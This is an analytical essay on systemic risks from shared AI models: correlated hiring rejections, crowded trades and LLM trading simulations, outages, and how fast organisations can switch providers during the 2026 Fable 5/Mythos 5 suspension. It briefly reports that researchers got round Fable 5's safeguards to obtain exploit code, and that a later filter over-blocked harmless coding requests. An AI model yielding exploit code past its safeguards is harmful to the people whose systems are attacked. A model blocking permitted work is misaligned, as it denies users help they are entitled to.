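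Finally, the assessor should ask who can repair the flaw and how long the repair would take at the slowest organisation that matters. CrowdStrike stopped its update within 78 minutes, but Tully and colleagues found some hospital services still down two days later. LiteLLM's users still had to replace their keys after the bad versions were removed. For a hosted model, the assessor can ask the provider for records of its last emergency repair, including how long each stage took. For downloaded weights, the assessor should ask each organisation when it last replaced its model and whether anyone who did the work is still there.

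## Shared judgements in finance and hiring

Even without an outage, faulty update or attack, a shared model can do harm while working as its developers intended, because everyone who uses it acts on the same judgement. Advice that would help one firm may do harm if a hundred firms follow it on the same day.

### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the applicants or buy a ranking from a vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. At some levels of accuracy, buying the ranking is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if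 neither bought it.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose one applicant among hundreds is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first half of the time, and the two recruiters err independently. The vendor's algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time. Whenever a list has someone else at the top, the outstanding applicant is too far down for either firm to reach.

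| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Chance that Firm 1 hires the outstanding applicant | Chance that Firm 2 does | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

If Firm 2 uses its recruiter, buying the ranking raises Firm 1's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 37.5% to 52.5%. If Firm 2 has already bought the ranking, buying it still raises Firm 1's chance, from 32.5% to 35%. So both firms buy, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it would have had if neither had bought. They do worse because a shared algorithm gives them only one chance to notice the outstanding applicant, while separate recruiters would give them two.

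In this example the paradox occurs only if the algorithm is right between about 67% and 75% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing it. Below it, a firm whose rival had bought the ranking would keep its own recruiter. The harm also disappears if the algorithm's mistakes are mild. If it ranked the outstanding applicant second in one in six of the cases where it got the top place wrong, the firm that hired second would hire that applicant often enough to bring the total back to 75%.

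Kleinberg and Raghavan's results also depend on how ranking errors are modelled. Under one standard model, sharing an algorithm has no effect, and where it does harm, the harm can be small. In one case, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower than with separate recruiters. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan also note that such losses could continue unnoticed, since no sudden failure draws attention to them.

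Kleinberg and colleagues prove that self-interested firms always secure at least half of the best possible total value, but the proof assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for employees who cost more than they contribute, and then sharing an algorithm can turn a positive total into a loss. The difference matters in finance, where a bad judgement usually loses money.

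### Crowded trades

A position is crowded when many investors have made the same bet and would want to get out at the same time. The best-known example among funds that choose investments by computer is from August 2007, when several large funds lost heavily on shares over a few days, although the wider stock market at first showed little sign of trouble.

The economists Khandani and Lo reconstructed the episode by simulating a typical strategy of the time. They suggested that one or more large funds had sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sales moved prices against everyone who had made similar bets, so other funds lost money and had to sell too. Because hedge funds keep their holdings secret, Khandani and Lo had to infer this from prices. On their account, the funds' models could cause these losses by favouring the same shares, even if they were right about which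 shares were good value.

Suppose ten funds each own $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of their own money and $80 million of borrowed money. Their lenders let them own shares worth up to five times their own money. If prices fall by 1%, each fund has $99 million of shares and $19 million of its own money. It may now own only $95 million of shares, so it has to sell $4 million.

Suppose a 1% fall in prices forces ten funds to sell shares. If they all own the same shares and their combined sales push prices down another 0.8%, this forces a second round of sales, which lowers prices by 0.64%, and so on. The total fall is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the original, or about 5%, and each fund loses more than a fifth of its own money. If the funds own different shares, each share has a tenth as many forced sellers, so the first round lowers its price by only 0.08% and the total fall is about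 1.1%.

Shared risk models can have the same effect on investors who have not borrowed. Suppose funds use a risk model under which they halve their holdings when prices become twice as volatile. This rule is sensible for one fund, but if every fund follows it, their sales make prices more volatile, which triggers further sales. The model's warning about volatility then proves right partly because the funds acted on it.

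### Regulators' warnings

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, has warned of "the potential for AI-based participants to take increasingly correlated positions" (*Financial Stability in Focus*, 2025, quoted by the blogger elmerdata in *Algorithmic Monoculture*). It thought this could happen because firms rely on the same few models or data sources, or because they separately arrive at very similar designs. Limiting each vendor's market share would not prevent firms from separately arriving at similar designs.

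A year later, parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank rejected the criticism and said it was already running simulations. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told the committee that the Bank was working with authorities in other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The tests were to focus on herding, in which investors copy one another or react in the same way.

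*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) also lists the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators in different countries, among the institutions that have identified AI-driven convergence as an emerging concern. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, returned to the subject in its annual report of June 2026. In elmerdata's paraphrase, the report called for supervisors to be able to see correlated exposures that come from models, as well as herding and possible collusion between algorithms.

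This lack of visibility makes the warnings hard to confirm or dismiss. A supervisor who sees many funds selling the same share cannot tell whether they used the same model, read the same news or independently reached the same sensible conclusion. Researchers have tried to learn more by building artificial markets, where they control what every trader knows.

### Language models as traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a simulated market in a single share. The researchers set the share's true value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90 over 100 rounds of trading. Some traders were copies of a language model, and the others bought and sold at random. The language-model traders saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a rough estimate of the true value.

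When the language models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as more of them traded. When they were the only traders, the average gap was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

In a further experiment, every trader also received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was mixed, the models still did better than random traders. But when all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high, the gap between price and value in a market made up entirely of language models was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order the models placed with mixed commentary pushed the price towards the true value, but with the false commentary that proportion fell to 42%, 54% and 68% for the three models.

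This shows that models can steady a market when their shared information is right and destabilise it when the information is wrong. It is weaker evidence that they would cause a crash on their own, because the false commentary told them to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment did not compare the models with human traders who had read the same eight items. Each simulated market used copies of a single language model, so the experiment could not show whether a mixture would have been safer. A mixture might not have helped much, since all the traders would still have read the same false commentary.

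Many traders have sometimes acted on the same wrong information. Meng and Chen cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose shares rose 67% almost instantly in after-hours trading because of a typing error. They present it as an example of algorithms reacting alike, although people who read the same wrong number would have had the same reason to buy.

Alongside the simulation, the researchers tested whether models agree for reasons other than the true value. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value could explain. What remained was correlated across models, more strongly among more capable ones. As they averaged more models, the variation in the average levelled off at about half that of a single model, so even a very large group was equivalent to only about two independent traders.

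Some of this agreement may reflect good judgement. The scenarios also varied in recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and two sensible traders would respond to these in similar ways. In the simulated market, the researchers traced most of the behaviour that different models shared to the traders' identical starting cash and shares, which meant they reached their limits at about the same time. Real funds start from different positions, although leverage limits like those of the ten funds could make them act alike when prices fall.

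### US fund filings

Meng and Chen looked for convergence in real portfolios by comparing the shareholdings that large American investment managers must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. They scored similarity from 0, for two managers with no holdings in common, to 1, for two managers with the same shares in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.089 from 2013 to the autumn of 2016, and 0.100 from then until the end of 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. In the middle of 2020, during the pandemic, the average similarity temporarily reached 0.131.

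Meng and Chen chose the end of 2016 as the dividing line because investment managers were beginning to use deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Among other changes after 2016, a few technology companies grew to make up a much larger share of the American stock market, which would have made ordinary portfolios more alike even if no manager had used AI. The comparison also ends in 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so it provides almost no evidence about language models.

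One of Meng and Chen's tests tries to separate AI from other explanations. If managers who use AI make the same mistakes, their returns should stay close together in a crisis. If borrowing is the main problem, their returns should spread out as some have to sell sooner than others. Among managers they classified as AI users, the spread was 1.08 times as large in periods of stress as in calm periods, which was not a statistically significant change. Among the other managers, it was 1.41 times as large. This fits their theory, but they acknowledge that quarterly data cover few crises.

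Their headline figure, that AI makes extreme losses 18–54% larger, is an output of their model, not a measurement of losses in the filings. They calculated it with the formula 1/(1 − *r*), which also gave the total price fall for the ten funds. They estimated that *r* was between 0.15 and 0.35, using an AI adoption rate of 70% and a correlation of 0.60 between AI users' signals. They inferred the adoption rate from the growing similarity of portfolios, which assumes that AI caused the similarity.

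The theory also has a problem with market depth, which is a market's ability to absorb large trades without much change in price. In Meng and Chen's equations, trades move prices less as more investors adopt AI, which would normally mean a deeper market, yet they describe the result as a loss of depth. A more useful result is that, in their model, correlated signals alone make prices more volatile but do not amplify a crash. Amplification also requires feedback, in which AI predictions change the conditions they are meant to predict. In the example of the ten funds, the lenders' limits provided this feedback. Supervisors therefore need to know about borrowing and forced sales as well as which models investors share.

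### Applicants who meet the same judgement everywhere

Hiring provides better evidence from real decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants.

Pymetrics assessed job applicants with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, rather than a foundation model. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The classifier then recommended applicants whose results looked more like the employees'. It recommended 58% of applicants on average, and employers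 were likely to reject the rest without a person considering them.

About 10% of people who applied for four positions received no recommendation for any of them. As a rough comparison, if each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, about 3% would have been turned down for all four. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, received no recommendation.

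Pymetrics used 42 of its classifiers at more than one company, and an applicant who encountered the same classifier at two employers got the same score at both. This happened to few applicants, so most of the repeated rejections came from different classifiers that weighed the same game results in similar ways. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who had played badly could not try again for most of a year.

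Bommasani and colleagues then asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its classifiers, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic version, each person applied only for jobs that shared other applicants with the jobs they had really applied for. People had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

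The comparison with independent decisions overstates the effect of sharing a vendor. Its baseline is the chance that several randomly chosen applicants, one per employer, would all be rejected. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant would be rejected more often than average even if every employer used its own careful recruiter. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how much of the repeated rejection was deserved.

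They tried to address this by analysing an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American employers. Different employers' rejections were close to independent. But the researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for employers to agree on. The experiment therefore cannot show how often separate employers would reject the same real person.

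The records also show that a vendor's overall figures can hide discrimination in particular jobs. American regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 90%. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 80% by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of jobs. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs.

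Employers now use AI much more to read written applications. In a survey of 1,500 American hiring managers that elmerdata cites, 58% said they used AI for screening in 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, though the figures come from a company that sells résumé software. The pymetrics results may not carry over to these tools. *Picking on the Same Person* proposed that products built from the same components would fail the same people. As elmerdata notes, the paper's experiments reliably showed this for shared training data, but the results for shared foundation models were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted them. Separate language models also make correlated errors, so an applicant might be judged similarly by employers that use different vendors.

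### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan argue that these worries are mostly exaggerated, because sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people miss out either way. Separate algorithms would lead to more hiring only if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, which would mean there were more jobs.

Critics might reply that sharing affects who misses out, because a single algorithm is more likely to be biased against some group than 90 algorithms are to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that an applicant can miss out under separate algorithms without being ranked last by all of them. Someone could be second on all 90 lists and still have no job if each firm has a different favourite. Whether sharing excludes a particular group more often depends on the algorithms. A single algorithm is also easier to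 inspect for bias than the combined effect of 90.

Separate algorithms also do not guarantee that applicants take turns being rejected. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three applicants A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. They hire A and C and reject B. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again. If they had shared either ranking and reversed it the next year, A and C would each have been rejected once.

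People might also lose the chance to improve their prospects by learning from a rejection and trying elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience, and that separate algorithms favour people who have the means to make many applications. They regard a system that judges people only by things they cannot change as a caricature of monoculture. Pymetrics came close to such a system for short periods, because an applicant's game results were fixed for 330 days.

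Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Separate algorithms can identify different good applicants, as the two recruiters did. A shared algorithm may also keep choosing people already known to be good and never gather information about the others. They proved that in a simplified setting, where people repeatedly choose between two uncertain options, separate groups are more likely to discover the better one in the long run. They call this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, although they note that large online platforms already experiment with uncertain choices, which reduces the problem.

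As a remedy, they propose combining the separate algorithms into one that averages their judgements. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms made the best hires with this combined algorithm, slightly worse hires with separate algorithms, and worse hires still with one ordinary shared algorithm. The combined algorithm uses every estimate of an applicant's ability, whereas a firm with its own algorithm uses only one. In another simulation, where firms learned from the people they hired, the combined algorithm again led to better hires overall than separate algorithms did, and left society with about as much knowledge of who the best applicants were.

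Correlated errors would reduce the benefit of combining algorithms. In the simulations, one algorithm's typical error was 0.5. Averaging ten independent algorithms reduces it to about 0.16, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 0.40. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that combining may be impractical. To combine the judgements of hundreds of hiring managers, a vendor would have to collect them all, and by then the managers would have done the work that the algorithm was meant to save. Firms that are good at spotting talent would also have little reason to share their judgements with competitors.

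The defence does not remove the concern about the people pymetrics rejected repeatedly. Their rejections probably left more jobs for other applicants, so total employment may not have changed. But one person who is out of work for ten months may suffer more in total than ten people who are each out of work for a month, because savings run out and later employers may be suspicious of a long gap.

### Where there is no fixed total

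Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument about exclusion holds only if the number of jobs is limited and firms cannot hire the same person. They give film awards as an exception, because every ceremony could choose the same actor. A shared ranking could therefore leave more actors without a prize.

Medical diagnosis also has no fixed number of correct results, so one tool's failure to recognise a patient's illness does not make another tool more likely to find it. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of commercial products for analysing text, images and speech. The products all succeeded or all failed on the same cases more often than independent products would have. Improvements to one product mostly helped people whom other products already served well.

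The researchers also compared three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin conditions. On darker skin, the models were right or wrong together more often than if their errors had been independent, and on lighter skin slightly less often. The dermatologists showed no such difference. This makes it less likely that the pictures of darker skin were harder for everyone, though two dermatologists are a small sample. Patients with darker skin might therefore gain less from a second AI opinion than from a human one.

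Competition has opposite effects in hiring and in the stock market. When one firm hires the top applicant, other firms have to choose someone else. The stock market also has a fixed total in a sense, because every share one investor sells has to go to another, but the price can change. A fund that sells lowers the price, which gives other funds more reason to sell, especially if they have borrowed money.

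Market forces can still help, since an investor with a different view can profit by buying shares that others have sold too cheaply, and a firm can gain by hiring applicants whom a shared algorithm overlooks. In August 2007, prices recovered much of their fall within days, which suggests that buyers stepped in. But buyers need spare cash at the right moment, and the recovery came too late for funds that had already been forced to sell.

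The combined algorithm can be tested on the same problem. Suppose 100 funds own the same share, and each sells if its model judges the share badly overpriced. Each model makes this judgement wrongly on 10% of days, and the models' errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3 with one another. The combined algorithm averages all 100 estimates, and every fund follows the result. The last two columns of the table show the average number of funds that sell beyond what the market can absorb.

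| What the funds use | Funds selling wrongly on an average day | Sellers beyond capacity per day, if the market can absorb 20 | Sellers beyond capacity per day, if it can absorb 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary shared model | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 separate models | 10 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| One combined model | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The combined model is far better than an ordinary shared model because averaging cancels many of the mistakes. It gives a false alarm on only about 1% of days, but on those days all 100 funds sell. With separate models, more than half of the funds sell wrongly on about 1% of days too, but 90 or more do so only about once in 50,000 days. The combined model is safer than separate models if the market can absorb only 20 sellers, since 20 or more separate funds are often wrong together, but separate models are safer if it can absorb 50.

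If the damage grows with the square of the excess, as collective losses did in Belgaid's fertiliser model, the separate models are better in both cases, because a sale by all 100 funds is then so destructive. Hedden and Raghavan's remedy therefore works in a market only when a sale by everyone is not much worse per seller than a sale by half. The single combined model would also have its own outages and security flaws, so each fund would need to keep its own model working as a backup.

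## Whether users can switch when a model is lost

A backup model protects a fund or a hospital only if staff can start using it in time. For each task an organisation gives to a model, an assessor can compare how long switching takes with how long the work can stop before serious harm begins. The organisation is exposed if the work cannot wait until the original model returns or the switch is complete, whichever comes first.

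The figures in this table are invented.

| Task | How long the work can stop | Switching time | Effect of a three-hour outage | Effect of a 19-day suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking ambulance calls | 5 minutes | 1 day | Harm | Harm |
| Answering a medical helpline | 1 day | 3 weeks | No serious harm | Harm |
| Paying insurance claims | 2 weeks | 1 week | No serious harm | No serious harm |
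| Polishing a law firm's letters | Months | Minutes | No serious harm | No serious harm |

The insurer takes longer to switch than the ambulance service but is much safer, because claims can wait. The ambulance service would gain little by cutting its switching time from a day to an hour, since patients can wait only five minutes. It needs a fallback that is always ready, such as a printed list of questions that call handlers still practise using. The helpline can survive most outages but not a long suspension, so its managers should try to shorten the three weeks it needs to switch.

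### What makes switching slow

Some of the delay comes from the software. Organisations adjust their prompts, the written instructions they give a model, to suit the model they use. Another model may interpret the same prompt differently, or return its answer in a form that their other software cannot read. Staff also have to find every place where their systems call the old model. After the US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases and routing rules for hidden connections. An alias is a label, such as "latest", that the provider can point at a new model, so a company that uses one can come to depend on a model that nobody there chose.

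Legal and contractual checks come next. Greenberg Traurig says a company may have to review data-handling restrictions, promises to customers, validation procedures and industry rules, among other things, before it moves work to another model. A hospital may need a new agreement before it can send patient records to a different provider. It can sign that agreement years in advance, but few managers will think of it until they need it.

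Re-testing can take longer. If a hospital wants to test a new triage tool on 50 cases of a condition that one patient in 1,000 has, it will need about 50,000 past records, each with the correct diagnosis. It can't begin until the data agreement is in place.

Returning the work to people is often the slowest step, and it takes even longer when competitors have lost the same model, because the organisations will all be recruiting from the same pool. An organisation that estimates its switching time as if no one else were switching will therefore underestimate it.

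The software company Zapier surveyed 542 American executives whose organisations pay for AI, and 89% thought they could change vendors within four weeks (Flanigan, 2026, *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*). But of the two-thirds who had already tried to move between AI platforms, only 42% described the move as smooth. The others said it had failed or had taken much more effort than they expected. Only 6% of all the executives said they could stop using their main vendor without any interruption.

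IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 executives in 16 countries. According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, 71% said changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, and 81% said a seven-day outage would cause severe or critical disruption. In Zapier's survey, 54% thought they could switch within five working days. If the two groups are similar, many organisations would, by their own estimates, suffer serious disruption before they finished switching. IBM and Zapier both sell products meant to make switching easier, which gives them a reason to emphasise the difficulty. The executives were also describing their own businesses, so "critical" may mean lost revenue rather than danger to anyone.

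### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fullest recent test of whether users can switch began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published that day. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

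The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Customers therefore had only a rough idea of how long they would be without the models.

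The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, though customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the episode as the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended.

The restored Fable 5 was also slightly different because Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses to expect more of this rerouting, and noted that standard enterprise accounts would have to buy credits to use the model. An organisation that had tested Fable 5 for its own work in June could not assume that the results still held in July, so returning to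 a model can require some of the same checks as switching away from it.

### What customers did and lost

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, provides some evidence of where users went. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a self-published study of this traffic, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The study concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

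That conclusion is doubtful, because GLM-5.2 would probably have gained users anyway. Z.ai released it on 16 June, published its weights and charged about a tenth of Fable 5's price. DeepSeek and Google also lost share during June, although nobody had suspended their models. Total traffic on OpenRouter had grown by a third, so the study's figures imply that Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Most of Anthropic's customers there seem to have gone back to its older models or never left them.

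Some users can switch models quickly. GLM's daily traffic on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens on 15 June to 600 billion on 17 June. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for changing models. Most of them are also developers, who can judge a new model's code by running it, so they can switch more easily than a hospital could.

Other customers described losses. Companies had been using Mythos 5, and before it a more limited predecessor, to look for weaknesses in their own software. The security consultant Camille Stewart Gloster told Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), that the halt left them less time to prepare before attackers had similar tools. More than a hundred executives asked the government to lift the ban. A researcher quoted in Ynet's *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race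 into geopolitical test* said that a day and a half with the model had produced progress that would otherwise have taken her much longer.

The strongest claim came from Legion LegalTech, a legal software company. It sued the government, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model* reports that the model had been available for a little over three days. A company can hardly have rebuilt its business around a model in that time, though it might fear falling behind competitors. Legion also planned to ask for an injunction, which American courts normally grant only if the applicant shows irreparable harm.

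The consultancy Gartner judged in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 was so new. The older Claude models also kept working, so a typical customer could return to the model it had used on 8 June, with the same prompts, contracts and tests, and lose only what Fable 5 had added. Such a customer largely avoided the weeks that executives say switching takes.

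The suspension is therefore good evidence that a government can remove a model from every customer within hours, but it doesn't help much in estimating the harm to customers. Switching would be harder if an order covered all of one provider's models, or a model that businesses had used for two years while the provider retired its predecessors, but neither has happened.

A rival's newest model would not have been a safe alternative either. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (Information Matters, 2026) reports that the US government held back the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for twelve days, until 9 July. Both companies' older models remained on sale, but at the end of June their best new models were waiting for permission from the same government department. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre, had predicted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds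 alarms for AI industry* (2026) that customers would start to see this risk in models from OpenAI and Google too.

Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the Cabinet Office had asked the business department for an urgent assessment of what would happen if British consumers and businesses lost access to leading AI models. The assessment was due within weeks of August, but no estimate of the cost appears to be public. Any estimate would depend heavily on whether it assumed older models would stay available.

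### Outages

Outages are far more common than suspensions and usually end the same day. Ookla, which measures internet performance, examined 471 days of American complaints on Downdetector, a website where people report service problems. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

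The method exaggerates the difference between Claude and ChatGPT. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 because few people used it, which lowered its median for the whole period. As its users multiplied, an ordinary fault could produce ten times that median. ChatGPT started with many users and a high median, so it had to fail very badly to count. It had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service, including one with about 68,000. The data also measure how many people complained, not how long they were without the service.

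Some outages begin in the infrastructure that AI providers depend on. On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services' database service DynamoDB failed, and nine days later Microsoft's cloud had a fault in Front Door, which directs web traffic. According to Ookla's analysis, both failures quickly became visible to people using AI. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and many unrelated services unreachable for several hours.

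A shared fault may also have contributed to the problems that ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* give the times and the companies' explanations.

| Provider | Start (UTC) | Duration | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
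| Anthropic | about 13:23 | nearly 3 hours | An infrastructure issue, with no outside supplier named |
| SpaceXAI | 13:30 | up to 3½ hours | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI | about 14:43 | 34 minutes, then a second period | A routing error |

Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no fault. A business that normally used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup could have found both failing for about half an hour. A law firm could easily wait that long, but it is six times as long as the ambulance service in the first table can wait.

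The companies did not identify a common cause, but there are some grounds for suspecting that two of them shared one. Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's troubles started seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which means other companies were using the computers that failed. An assessor should ask Anthropic whether it was one of them. OpenAI's fault began more than an hour later and sounds like a separate problem. According to CircleID, Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time.

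Outages also coincide by chance more often than people expect. If the 51 bad days in Ookla's data had fallen independently over the 90 days of the quarter, two or more of the four services would have had a bad day on the same date about five times. Three or more would have done so about once in fifteen months. An overlap within a few hours, as in September, would be rarer. However, providers may be more likely to fail when American offices open and demand rises, even if they share no equipment.

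The same caution applies to a larger cluster. Within a week in November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had technology outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link. If 100 large organisations each had one newsworthy outage every two years, at independent times, four or more would fail in the same week nearly once a year, and people would remember that week rather than the others.

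The outages could still be loosely connected, because many organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had found, and repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such a repair for the National Security Agency's outage. The timing is a reason to look for a shared cause, but to show one, an investigator needs to find the component or change that the failed systems had in common.

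### Whether the other providers have room

Even a customer who can switch in minutes needs another provider with spare capacity. In an invented example, three providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's AI work, and each is using 80% of its computing capacity. Their capacities are therefore 62.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the country's AI work, which leaves 12.5%, 7.5% and 5% to spare.

| Provider that fails | Work that needs a new home | Spare capacity at the other two | Share of the work they can absorb |
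|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50 | 12.5 | 25% |
| Middle | 30 | 17.5 | 58% |
| Smallest | 20 | 20 | 100% |

If the largest fails, three-quarters of its customers' work has nowhere to go, however well those customers have prepared.

If a provider with market share *s* fails while every provider is using a fraction *u* of its capacity, the others have spare capacity equal to (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)/*u* of total demand. That is enough to replace the lost provider only if *u* is no more than 1 − *s*. The others can therefore replace a provider with half the market only if everyone normally runs at 50% of capacity or less. The country would then need 200 units of capacity for 100 units of work, compared with 125 if it had five equal providers.

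Providers have little reason to pay for the extra 75 units, since chips are expensive, lose value quickly, and would earn nothing on ordinary days if kept spare. Real providers' loads vary over the day, so an assessor should ask for the figure at the busiest hour.

The overflow can also harm organisations that never used the failed provider. The two surviving providers have 62.5 units of capacity between them. If all the failed provider's customers move their work to these two, demand rises to 100, and a provider that treats every request equally will have to refuse 37.5% of requests, including some from its existing customers.

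Giving urgent work priority solves much of the problem. If a tenth of the largest provider's work is urgent, that work needs only 5 units, and the other providers have 12.5 available. But a provider can prioritise an ambulance service only if it knows which requests are for ambulances, and a request that arrives through a software vendor's account may look like any other.

### Fallback contracts

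An organisation can pay a second provider for the right to move work to it in an emergency. Settling the data agreement and the price in advance can cut weeks from the switching time, but the contract doesn't necessarily reserve any computing capacity. If the middle provider in the example sold fallback contracts covering 30 units of the largest provider's work, it could easily honour each of them separately. If the largest provider failed, all of these customers would use their contracts at once, and the middle provider could serve only a quarter of the work.

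A customer should ask whether its backup provider reserves capacity for it and whether other customers share that reserve. Reserved capacity costs more because it means paying for idle machines, so it makes sense to buy it only for tasks that cannot wait. Gartner advises companies to check what their agreements say about availability and force majeure, the clause that excuses a supplier for events outside its control, because most did not anticipate a sudden government order.

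A company that uses several AI suppliers may still lack a fallback. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites research by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of large companies used three or more families of models. In the IBM survey, 73% of executives described their organisations as deliberately multi-vendor, but 69% said the variety came from business units choosing for themselves.

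### Routing between models

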